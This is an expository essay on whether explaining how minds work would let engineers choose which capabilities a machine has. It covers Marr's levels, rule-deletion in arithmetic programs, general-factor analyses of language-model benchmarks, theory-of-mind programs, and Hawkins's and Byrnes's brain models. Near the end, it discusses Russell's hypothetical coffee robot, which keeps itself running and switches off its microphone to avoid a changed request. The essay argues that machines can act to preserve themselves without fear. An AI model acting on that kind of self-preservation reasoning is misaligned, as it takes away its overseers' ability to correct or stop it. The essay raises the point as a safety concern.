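# Choosing What Machines Can Do by Explaining How Minds Work

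## What it means to choose a machine's capabilities

A capability is the ability to perform a type of task, such as adding two numbers, recognising a face or planning a route. A system's capability profile is the full set of its capabilities. For most of the history of engineering, engineers decided what that profile would be. A pocket calculator can multiply but can't play chess because its designers gave it a circuit for multiplying and none for chess. By contrast, developers train the neural networks behind present-day artificial intelligence on large amounts of data and discover much of what the networks can do afterwards.

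Some researchers want engineers to regain control over what machines can do. They hope that a scientific account of how minds work, part by part, would allow selective design, which means deciding in advance which capabilities a machine will have and which it will lack. The account might come from studying brains, handwritten programs, or trained networks that someone has managed to take apart. Zack Davis's essay *What Even Is This Timeline* imagines an extreme case, "masters of mind-engineering" who know how every part of the human brain works. Less knowledge might be enough, since a designer who wants to control one capability may need to understand only that one and those closely related to it.

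### Explaining and predicting

These researchers want what philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation, which shows how a system does something in terms of its parts, what each part does and how they are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now share: a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why organisation matters by contrasting a sandpile with a mantel clock. The pile's mass is the sum of its grains' masses, so swapping two grains doesn't change it, whereas swapping two parts of the clock stops the clock.

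Predicting what a system will do is different from explaining how it works. A flagpole's height can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall. The neuroscientist Sander van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a speedometer. Its pointer predicts a car's speed very well, but someone who knew only the pointer would know nothing about how the car drives. Bending the pointer will not slow the car down. Van Bree therefore favours judging whether people understand a mechanism by whether they can intervene on its parts to get output B where the system would otherwise have given output A.

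A good predictor can beat a good explanation on a test. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations, while EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the strength of gravity and *t* the time. LOOK-UP gets 83% of the test items right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Chen and colleagues use the pair to ask which program understands falling. For a designer, the practical difference is that EQUATION is much easier to adapt. Changing *g* from 9.8 to 1.6 adjusts all its predictions for the Moon, while LOOK-UP needs a new observation for every row.

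### Marr's three levels

A disappointment led the neuroscientist David Marr to ask what an explanation must contain before anyone can build from it. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists found single nerve cells that respond to very specific things, such as cells in the frog's retina that fire at small, dark, moving objects and cells in the cortex that respond to hands. Marr shared the excitement and in 1969 published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory for motor skills. But the theory, even if correct, did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982), makes the same point about sight: "finding a hand-detector certainly did not allow us to program one."

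Marr's remedy was to separate three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These constraints require addition and rule out multiplication. The second level is the procedure and the notation it uses. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column exceeds nine; Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The third level is the physical material. The register uses wires and transistors, but a child doing the same sum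 on paper may be following the same procedure with a brain. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a designer who understands one may still know little about the rest. Van Bree argues that much of what neuroscientists call a mechanism is only a location. Stimulating a brain region may disrupt a task, which shows where the work happens but not how the cells there do it. On this view, a neural mechanism includes both the procedure and the parts that carry it out. A designer who knows only the location may be able to disable an ability, but would need to know much more to build one.

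### Deleting the carry rule

A program that adds two-digit numbers by columns shows what the hope looks like when everything goes right. It needs five rules.

1. Start at the rightmost column.
2. Add the digits in the column, together with any 1 carried into it.
3. Write the last digit of that sum under the column.
4. If the sum is 10 or more, carry a 1 into the next column to the left.
5. Move one column to the left and go back to rule 2; stop when the column is empty.

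Given 27 + 15, the program adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the answer is 42. If we delete rule 4, the program still gets 36 for 21 + 15, because that sum needs no carry. For 27 + 15, it writes 2, leaves out the carried 1, adds 2 and 1, and answers 32.

A designer can work out from the rules alone which sums the altered program will get wrong, and by how much, without running it. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, the program adds 1,980 correctly, just under a quarter. These are the pairs in which neither column reaches ten. For all the others, its answer is too small by 10, 100 or 110. Someone who had only a record of the original program's answers would not know what to delete.

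Even here, the designer's choice is not entirely free, because one capability can depend on another that does not depend on it. The designer can build a machine that adds columns without carrying, but not the reverse, because carrying operates on the sums that rule 2 produces.

Psychologists have used deletions like this to model children's arithmetic. Young and O'Shea (1981) wrote a program that did written subtraction by following condition-and-action rules. Excluding mistakes in basic number facts, they accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that ten-year-olds made in over 1,500 problems by leaving out single rules or adding rules from other kinds of sum. A missing rule can evidently produce the kind of selective gap that real learners show.

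A less comfortable companion result comes from *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), which wrote out school subtraction as twelve rules and studied what happens when one is missing. One rule passes a borrow on to the next column when the digit to borrow from is a zero. Without it, the procedure still runs to the end but answers 207 − 128 with 179 instead of 79. Another rule handles columns where the lower number has no digits left. Without that one, the procedure attempts 27 − 4, writes 3 in the units column, and gets stuck trying to subtract a blank from 2. Brown and VanLehn argue that children who get stuck improvise, for example by skipping the step and giving 3 as the answer. An ordinary computer program halts and leaves the rest of the sum undone. Only two of the nine possible deletions leave a procedure that never gets stuck, even though the original fits on one page and its designers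 understood every line of it.

### How neural networks get their abilities

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. These weights determine what the network does, and there is no list of rules to edit. A large modern network has trillions of weights. At the start they are random and the output is nonsense.

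Training changes the weights step by step. The developer's software feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one and measures the error. It then calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the effect that a small change to each weight would have on the error. The software shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next examples. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict a huge body of text or other data. Some of that text contains sums. To predict what follows "27 + 15 =", the network has to produce 42, so training favours weights that get such sums right. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers to questions.

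No one writes a carry rule into a trained network. Developers choose the data, the measure of error and the general layout of the network, and the abilities follow from these. Something inside the network may perform the carrying, but it has no label and may be spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a primer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats the field's description of such systems as "grown, not built". *Search versus design* treats the same contrast as one between two kinds of engineering that differ mainly in how well people can understand their products. Developers do influence what forms inside a network, though indirectly. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) review evidence that richer, more natural training data can shape the mechanisms a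 model acquires and change how it generalises.

The AI systems of late 2026 prove conjectures that had been open for decades, and nobody can fully explain how they do it. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to completely understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted substantially towards safety work with nearer-term benefits.

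### Three claims that need different evidence

People who talk about designing minds from an explanation of how minds work often conflate three claims: that the explanation would let us add a capability, that it would let us leave one out, and that it would let us choose what the machine wants.

An explanation must be most complete when a designer uses it to add a capability. The designer needs the computation, a procedure for it and a material that can carry out the procedure, which is why Marr's hand-detector was no help. Designers can also add capabilities without an explanation, since pretraining adds many at once. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, criticises "makeism", a family of views that tie explaining cognition to remaking it. Some versions hold that whoever has remade cognition has thereby explained it. The paper's history of porcelain suggests what is wrong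 with that. European potters spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain, and one of the successes, bone china, came in 1794 and contained ash from cattle bones. It was a fine white ceramic, but it showed rather little about how potters in Jingdezhen made theirs. Similarly, a network that adds correctly shows rather little about how a child does it. An explanation might let designers add a chosen ability without also adding many they didn't want.

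Leaving a capability out requires a different kind of knowledge. A person who has found rule 4 can delete it without a theory of why column addition works, but they should know what else rule 4 does. They can have a shallow understanding of the part itself as long as they reliably know how it connects to other parts. Developers can also try to leave a capability out without understanding any mechanism, by keeping the relevant material out of the training data. If a machine lacks the capability as intended, it is therefore necessary to ask which method was responsible.

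A capability profile does not specify a machine's drives, which determine what it uses its capabilities for. A chess program scores positions and picks the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will use the same knowledge of the game to try to lose. Developers already try to choose drives, largely through training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. If this training worked perfectly, it would show that training can instil values, but it would not be evidence that anyone knows which parts of the network hold them.

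### Three conditions

For an explanation to give designers the choice they want, three things have to be true.

1. The capability has separable parts: something in the system does this job and does little else.
2. The designer knows which part does what.
3. The designer can make the part, or omit it, without spoiling the others.

A mechanism may not have separable parts. The philosopher James Woodward's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the rule governing each component can be changed independently of the rest. The minimal definition drops this requirement to include mechanisms whose parts are only partly separable. A complete and correct explanation of a capability could therefore show that it has no part of its own. There is some reason to expect separable parts in brains. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used a parable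 of two watchmakers who are repeatedly interrupted by customers. The one who builds from stable subassemblies loses a little work at each interruption, while the other loses the whole watch. Simon argued that evolution should likewise favour systems whose parts interact more within themselves than with each other. Training by gradients involves no such interruptions, so the parable applies poorly, if at all, to neural networks. And people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. This pattern, which psychologists summarise as a general factor, makes it harder to say what one separate capability would be.

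To learn which part of a machine does what, the designer has to change a part and see whether the right ability changes and whether the abilities that should stay the same do so. Correlation alone does not show this. For example, blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, but that does not by itself make blood flow part of the explanation of how they perform them.

Removing one part can spoil the others even when the parts are separate and their roles are known. Brown and VanLehn's subtraction procedure had distinct rules with known jobs, but seven of the nine deletions left it liable to get stuck because the remaining rules relied on the missing one. A designer must then write something to fill the gap, which takes more understanding than deleting the rule did.

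## Deciding what counts as a separate capability

A designer who wants to leave out one capability first has to know that it is separate from the others. Everyday words are a poor guide to this. "Arithmetic", for example, covers adding, estimating and seeing which sum a word problem calls for, and a machine might do all of these with one part or with several. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) used the literature on human cognition to compile a list of 14 domains and 91 subskills, from perception to moral reasoning. They say they have not independently validated the dependencies they propose between the domains, so the list offers only candidates for separate capabilities.

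Researchers have three ways to test whether a candidate counts as a separate capability. They can check whether scores on two tasks rise and fall together across many systems, whether one mechanism carries out both tasks, and whether damage can remove one ability and spare the other. Scores are by far the easiest evidence to collect, but they are the least useful for working out what a designer could remove.

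### From correlations to a factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single underlying ability, the general factor or *g*, explains why scores on different mental tests correlate. Psychologists look for such underlying dimensions using a family of methods called factor analysis. Suppose many people take tests in arithmetic, chess and French, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

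1. Rescale the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The total variance of the three tests is then 3.
2. Write the correlations in a table of three rows and three columns, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 in the other six cells.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests on which people differ most, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the weight 1/√3.
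4. Compute the variance of that sum. With these weights, it is the total of the nine cells divided by three: (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6. This is the first eigenvalue of the table.
5. Divide by the total variance: 2.6 / 3 = 87%.

The remaining 0.4 is split equally between two other dimensions, which describe relative strengths, such as being better at chess than at French. The 87% should be compared with 33%, which is the share the first dimension would have if the three tests were unrelated. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*.

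Strictly speaking, these steps are principal component analysis, which includes the variance unique to each test. Factor analysis in the narrow sense models only the variance that tests share. In the example, it gives each test a loading of 0.894 on the common factor, because 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance instead of 87%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable.

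Analysts also need a rule for how many dimensions to keep, and a common one is parallel analysis. They shuffle the scores within each test, which removes any real relation between tests, and then recompute the eigenvalues. They repeat this thousands of times and keep only the dimensions whose original eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled data.

### One factor across language models

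The same calculation works with AI models instead of people, and with benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) instead of mental tests. Three studies from 2026 did this, and each found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

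Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five core benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical figure for people. If five tests all correlated equally, a first component explaining 50% of the variance would imply correlations of about 0.38, while one explaining 90% would imply correlations of about 0.88.

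This does not show that language models have a more unified intelligence than people do, because Krakauer's sample runs from models of 2023 to much stronger ones released later. Vocabulary and arithmetic would also correlate strongly in a sample of children aged five to fifteen, since both improve with age. When Krakauer removes the linear effect of release date from every benchmark, the first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%.

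The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a different comparison, between models released in different periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories beginning to specialise. That may be right, but average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation, which lowers correlations even without specialisation. The figure was lower still, at 64%, for models from September 2024 onwards, but it is based on only four models and four benchmarks. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor in any case where Krakauer could apply it, and four models were too few for the test.

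Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, which Krakauer reads as a sign of hidden trade-offs between abilities. Most of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so what remains of a model's scores must add up to about zero, and a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit elsewhere. In the example of arithmetic, chess and French, every pair would correlate at −0.5 after the subtraction, even though the example contains no trade-offs. With five tests the figure is −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's average. The pairs that depart from this average are more interesting. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate positively (+0.59), while school arithmetic and graduate-level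 science have a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

One general factor still dominated the scores of newer models, which suggests that it has not been breaking up since 2024. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot of 96 configurations scored on all twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is one model at one setting, so some models appear more than once.) The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79 from random data, while the second component's eigenvalue was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The benchmarks differ from Krakauer's, so the percentages can't be compared to measure a trend.

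Zhu then ran a harder test using the four of the twelve benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional tasks or multi-step use of software. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with linear prediction methods, which worked best. With methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better. A single number evidently captures most of the differences between these models, but probably misses a little.

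### What the benchmarks measure

A factor can only be as informative as the tests that go into it. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists reasons a score may not reflect a capability. For example, a model's training data may have included the test questions, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift its score considerably.

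In selective design, a test score can mislead developers about which capability they have removed. If they try to remove arithmetic and the score collapses, they may have removed the ability to read word problems instead. If the score holds up, the model may be reproducing memorized answers rather than calculating.

The choice of tests also affects how broad the general factor looks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version barely correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (*r* = 0.09). Ten models are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but the result is a reminder that developers and leaderboards favour certain kinds of task. The models did better when the patterns came as text. People did better with pictures, getting 81%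 correct in earlier research, compared with about 43% on the text version in a pilot with nine participants. Abstract reasoning may be at least two separate capabilities in a language model, even if it is a single capability in people.

The number of factors also depends on analysts' choices. Zhu notes that earlier teams, using other models, tasks and rules for keeping factors, found either three or eight. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from an open leaderboard and adopted one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that gains from scaling up on one benchmark could accompany losses on another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all abilities are really one.

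### Three machines with the same scores

A dominant factor does not show that all capabilities come from one source, or that a designer has to take all of them or none. The correlations behind it compare different machines, so they don't show what would happen if a designer removed one capability from a single machine. For example, more expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better stereos, but a mechanic can still take out the stereo and leave the engine.

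Scores in arithmetic, chess and French can correlate strongly across machines even if each subject has its own circuit, with no shared parts. This could happen if developers with bigger budgets gave all three circuits more units and more training data. If each score is the sum of the budget's effect, with variance 4, and independent random variation in that circuit, with variance 1, then any two scores have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so they correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 2.6, so a single factor dominates, even though deleting the arithmetic circuit would leave the French circuit intact.

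In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another way to get the same result. He suggested that the mind contains many small elements and that every test draws on a large sample of them. Suppose a machine has 100 elements that vary independently, and each subject uses 80 of them, chosen at random. Two subjects will share 64 elements on average, and 64/80 is again 0.8. This time, deleting everything the machine uses for arithmetic would also ruin most of its French.

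Spearman's own idea gives a third machine, in which one central engine does most of the work for every subject.

| Inside each machine | Correlation of any two tests | First eigenvalue | French after deleting everything arithmetic uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits that all grow with the budget | 0.8 | 2.6 | Intact |
| 100 small elements, 80 for each subject | 0.8 | 2.6 | 16 of its 80 elements remain |
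| One engine plus a small circuit for each subject | 0.8 | 2.6 | Only the small French circuit remains |

A designer needs to know the entanglement of two capabilities, the degree to which they share the same internal structure. The three machines differ in entanglement, but their tables of correlations are identical, so no analysis of these scores could distinguish them.

Low correlations also would not settle whether two abilities are separate capabilities. A part that works equally well in every machine adds nothing to the correlations, however many abilities would fail without it. For example, playing chess and playing the piano both require a beating heart, but hearts contribute almost nothing to the correlation between the two skills, because nearly everyone tested has one that works.

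Real models resemble the machines with separate circuits and unequal budgets in part, since size certainly accounts for some of the general factor. Kearns found that the dominant factor on an open leaderboard looked like a proxy for model size, and that it disappeared in a statistical model that treated size separately. Zhu, summarising the same work, reports that removing the predicted effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If size had been the only common cause, the correlation would have fallen to about zero. Developers had not published the sizes of most models in Zhu's own sample, so Zhu used release date instead, which accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. For the 58 configurations with known training compute (the total amount of calculation used in training), adding that figure did not strengthen the correction.

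These tasks therefore still have something in common after the available corrections. Krakauer takes the strong factor among models released within months of each other as the best evidence against a merely statistical explanation. However, developers often release large and small versions of a model on the same day, and no correction so far has captured the differences between developers in data quality and training methods. The remaining correlation could come from shared parts or from those differences.

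The general factor is evidence that ordinary training currently improves many abilities together, so a developer who wants an unusual capability profile has to use other methods. Developers have already tried to remove particular bodies of knowledge from networks, and the discussion of training covers the results.

### Looking inside and doing damage

A shared mechanism is more direct evidence of entanglement than any correlation. In the column-addition program, a designer can see from the rules that carrying depends on the column sums, but in a brain or a trained network, someone has to discover the mechanism first.

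Damaging a system can help show whether two capabilities are separate, even without a full account of the mechanism. In an ablation, researchers switch off or replace part of a system and record which abilities suffer. If one ability suffers and another survives, that is only weak evidence that they are separate, because the lost ability may just be harder. In dim light, for example, people can still read headlines but not small print, because small print is harder to read, not because the eye has a separate part for it.

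Researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs performance on task 1 but not task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. Two tasks that differ only in difficulty don't normally produce this pattern, because either kind of damage should impair performance more on the harder task.

Even a double dissociation can mislead. In 2001, Van Orden, Pennington and Stone gathered extensive evidence that some pattern of brain damage can dissociate almost any two supposed mental functions. If every pair passes, the test does not show which functions are real parts of the mind. The problem is worst when investigators search through many patients with unplanned injuries for a pair that fits. Experimenters with a machine can do better by naming a part in advance, predicting which tasks will fail and which will survive damage to it, and comparing the effects with those of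 equally large damage elsewhere. An MIT study of 46 tasks, which applies ablation to trained networks, belongs with the search for mechanisms in those networks.

### Where a theory of mind ends

All these tests assume that someone can say where the ability begins and ends. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, shows how hard that can be. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that a self-contained part of the mind should have only limited access to information from outside that part, whereas deciding what to believe may require anything a person knows. For example, the reader of a detective story may spot a liar by knowing something about tides or train timetables.

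Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point to the same difficulty in working code in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. Baker and colleagues published a program in 2017 that takes as input a cartoon of a graduate student looking for a food truck. From the student's path, the program infers which food the student prefers and where the student expected each truck to be. Its answers closely match people's judgements. But the code that updates beliefs is mixed with code that calculates the walking distance between two parking spots and code that stops the student from walking through walls. Chandra and colleagues complain that nothing in the program marks "where the theory of mind ends and the theory of parking spots begins."

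A sceptic like Fodor would say that no program can avoid this. The program needs walls and distances to explain why the student took one path and not another, but once it includes them, it is no longer a model of theory of mind alone. Chandra and colleagues disagree. They propose treating a theory of mind as a programming language in which people can write many such programs.

The language, called memo, has special words such as "thinks", "knows", "wants" and "chooses". Its compiler, the software that translates a memo program into something a computer can run, contains the general rules for updating beliefs and for choosing actions that serve an agent's goals. The programmer supplies the streets, the walls and the possible moves. Database languages work the same way. SQL, the most common one, can find the ten cheapest two-bedroom flats near a station without any built-in knowledge of flats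 or stations.

The compiler also enforces the theory. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has gone to. If a programmer tells Zoe to choose whichever bar Ali is in, memo reports an error, because Zoe can't know where he is. In an ordinary language for probabilistic programs, a similar mistake runs without an error and gives the pair a nearly 100% chance of meeting. A programmer can also leave out one part of the theory in memo, much like deleting the carry rule. Chandra and colleagues remove "thinks" to model three-year-olds, who systematically fail tasks that require them to represent someone else's false belief.

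This is a good answer to Fodor for systems that people build by hand, but it does not settle whether brains are organised in a similar way. Chandra and colleagues cite brain scans in which one network of regions responded strongly to stories about what people think but not to stories about physical representations, while the language network responded equally to both. These scans are consistent with a division of labour, but they do not show that either network could do its work without the other.

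Removing theory of mind from a system that also contains a trained network would be harder still. Chandra and colleagues demonstrated a system in which a language model supplied general knowledge and wrote the memo program. They told it that Travis, who lives in San Diego, looked up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends and then bought a plane ticket, and asked whether Travis thought she was at Irvine. The system answered that he probably did not, since Irvine is close enough to drive to. The memo program inferred what Travis believed, but the language model first had to identify the question as one about beliefs and estimate how attractive each way of travelling to each campus would be. Language models can also answer questions like this without memo. Deleting memo would therefore remove a carefully bounded theory of mind but leave whatever theory of mind the language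 model had picked up from human writing.

### Parts of a good model that are not parts of the brain

Psychologists have already divided many abilities into parts, in models that predict human behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that the parts named in a good model need not correspond to physical parts. Such models may therefore be an unreliable guide to what to build or remove.

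ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories, is one of Weiskopf's main examples. It stores past examples and compares each new object with them along dimensions such as colour and size. Attention gates adjust how much each dimension counts, so that colour can matter more in one task and size in another. The model accounts for a good deal of data on how people categorise. Each gate represents an effect of attention, and large areas of the brain may produce that effect together, so the brain need not contain a specific place where attention enters the process.

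In what Weiskopf calls functional abstraction, the modeller divides the system by what gets done, and the divisions may cut across the anatomy. Modellers also represent a diffuse condition as a single thing. For example, a model of how people understand sentences has a limited supply of "activation", which stands for the combined state of chemical signalling, energy supply and wiring in several regions. Modellers sometimes add parts they know are fictional. JIM, a model of object recognition, coordinates its units through links that carry signals at infinite speed. Nothing in a brain could do that, although distant brain regions do synchronise their activity somehow.

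One objection is that such models are unfinished, and that neuroscientists will match their parts to physical ones as they fill in the details. Weiskopf grants that this may happen in some cases, but expects that in others more detail will only divide the functional parts into smaller functional parts. The philosopher Stuart Glennan would still call the models mechanistic, because a part can be complex and spread over a wide area. Weiskopf replies that if any spread-out process counts as a part, it becomes unclear where one mechanism ends and another begins. The dispute is partly about the word "mechanism", but Weiskopf's reply matters in practice to a designer, who can't remove a part without knowing where it ends.

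The argument matters much more for removing capabilities than for adding them. ALCOVE runs as a computer program, and the attention gates are real parts of that program. A programmer can keep, change or delete them and see how categorisation suffers, whether or not the brain has anything like them. Someone who wants to remove the same capacity from a brain or a trained network can't assume that it has such a part, even if a model with that part predicts its behaviour well.

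## Taking the design from the brain

Brain anatomy may give designers a way to separate knowledge from desires, though not one skill from another. Some researchers argue that brains keep an animal's knowledge largely apart from its desires. If so, engineers could copy the parts responsible for knowledge, leave out most of those responsible for desires, and build a machine with something like human understanding but no anger, ambition or fear of death.

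### A map that wants nothing

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing before turning to brain research, makes the case for taking the design from the brain in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He divides the brain into a new part, the neocortex, and an old part, which is everything else. The neocortex is a wrinkled sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick that would be the size of a large dinner napkin if flattened. Hawkins thinks it produces almost everything people call intelligence, including vision, language, mathematics and engineering. The old part supplies hunger, fear and the other drives and emotions.

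Hawkins believes that the neocortex is easier to copy than it looks because most of its complexity comes from learning. Its circuitry looks much the same in the regions for sight, touch and language. The neocortex consists of about 150,000 repeating columns, according to a brain researcher who reviewed the book for The Humanist. If every column runs the same learning procedure, what a region does depends mainly on the signals it receives. Hawkins adds that blind people use their visual cortex for other purposes, and that the human neocortex expanded within a few million years, long enough to make more copies of one mechanism but probably too short to evolve many new ones. An engineer would therefore have to discover only one learning procedure and could ignore the old brain's many specialised parts.

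Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which shows how to reach a place but doesn't make anyone want to go there. The neocortex's model of the world likewise "by itself has no goals or values". Suppose a hungry animal knows of two places with food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. In Hawkins's account, the neocortex supplies both routes but no preference between them. Older brain structures associate tigers with danger and release chemicals that stop the animal from crossing the field. A machine with only an artificial neocortex would know about the tigers but wouldn't mind them, or mind being unplugged. Leaving out a drive would then take no effort, because a machine would have only the drives someone deliberately built.

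People will want machines that do more than map the world, however. Hawkins himself says that robots sent to build on Mars shouldn't sit idle, so someone has to give them goals. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, accepts much of Hawkins's picture of the brain but thinks it is incomplete on this point. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that the safety of a cortex on its own is irrelevant, since developers will always attach something that supplies motives.

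Goals also produce subgoals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so plans that keep it running score better. If the robot predicts that its owner is about to ask for tea instead, it still scores its plans by whether coffee arrives, so switching off its own microphone scores well. Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts a first request and ignores all later ones. In Russell's example, that behaviour follows from an ordinary goal and an accurate map, without the designer choosing it.

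"Fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise" would be a better goal, but someone would have to install it reliably in a system that learns. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), in which Byrnes explains his revisions, adds that dangerous subgoals come from preferences about the future, especially the distant future, and that not all motives are of this kind. Hawkins is probably right that a machine need not have a human fear of death. But he is wrong to infer that it would let people unplug it, because a machine can act to preserve itself without feeling fear.

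The reviewer in The Humanist objects that the neocortex and the older structures are so closely connected that it is hard to see how either could work separately, much as a graphics chip speeds up a computer but can't run without the central processor. Birds also do some very intelligent things without a neocortex. This suggests that Hawkins drew his boundary in the wrong place, since birds have a related structure, the pallium, which may do a similar job. The close connections are a more serious problem, but they show only that a cortex needs signals from elsewhere, and it may not need the particular signals that produce jealousy or hunger.

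### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch, rather than by whether it is old or new. A part learns from scratch if its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience. By this test, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, forms a steering subsystem. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago, and fruit flies seem to have a similar division.

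The steering subsystem resembles what programmers call business logic, which is code that applies specific rules to specific cases. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another makes a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird of prey. The steering subsystem also sends the rewards that train the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, squirrels and humans have roughly similar learning machinery, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts and a human's for gaining social status, so the two learn very different things.

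The mouse's alarm also shows why it is hard to wire a motive into a learner. The visual cortex may learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do it, so it can't connect them to the circuit for running away. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own simple visual system, the superior colliculus. An engineer who wants a machine to be loyal to its friends has a similar problem, because nobody knows beforehand where in the network the concept of a friend will form during training.

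Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which an essay in Asterisk describes. They belong to the learning subsystem, and each learns to predict one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, babies laugh at a slight sign of danger when they are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict laughter from activity in the cortex could later respond to a joke, even though nothing in the steering subsystem represents jokes.

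Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Found in people? | What Byrnes expects in future machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plausibly needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to speech and human activity | Yes | Present |
| B. Human but optional | Compassion, guilt, disgust, hunger, fear of spiders | Usually | Absent unless someone works out how they function and persuades developers to add them |
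| C. Wholly new | Increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Present by default |

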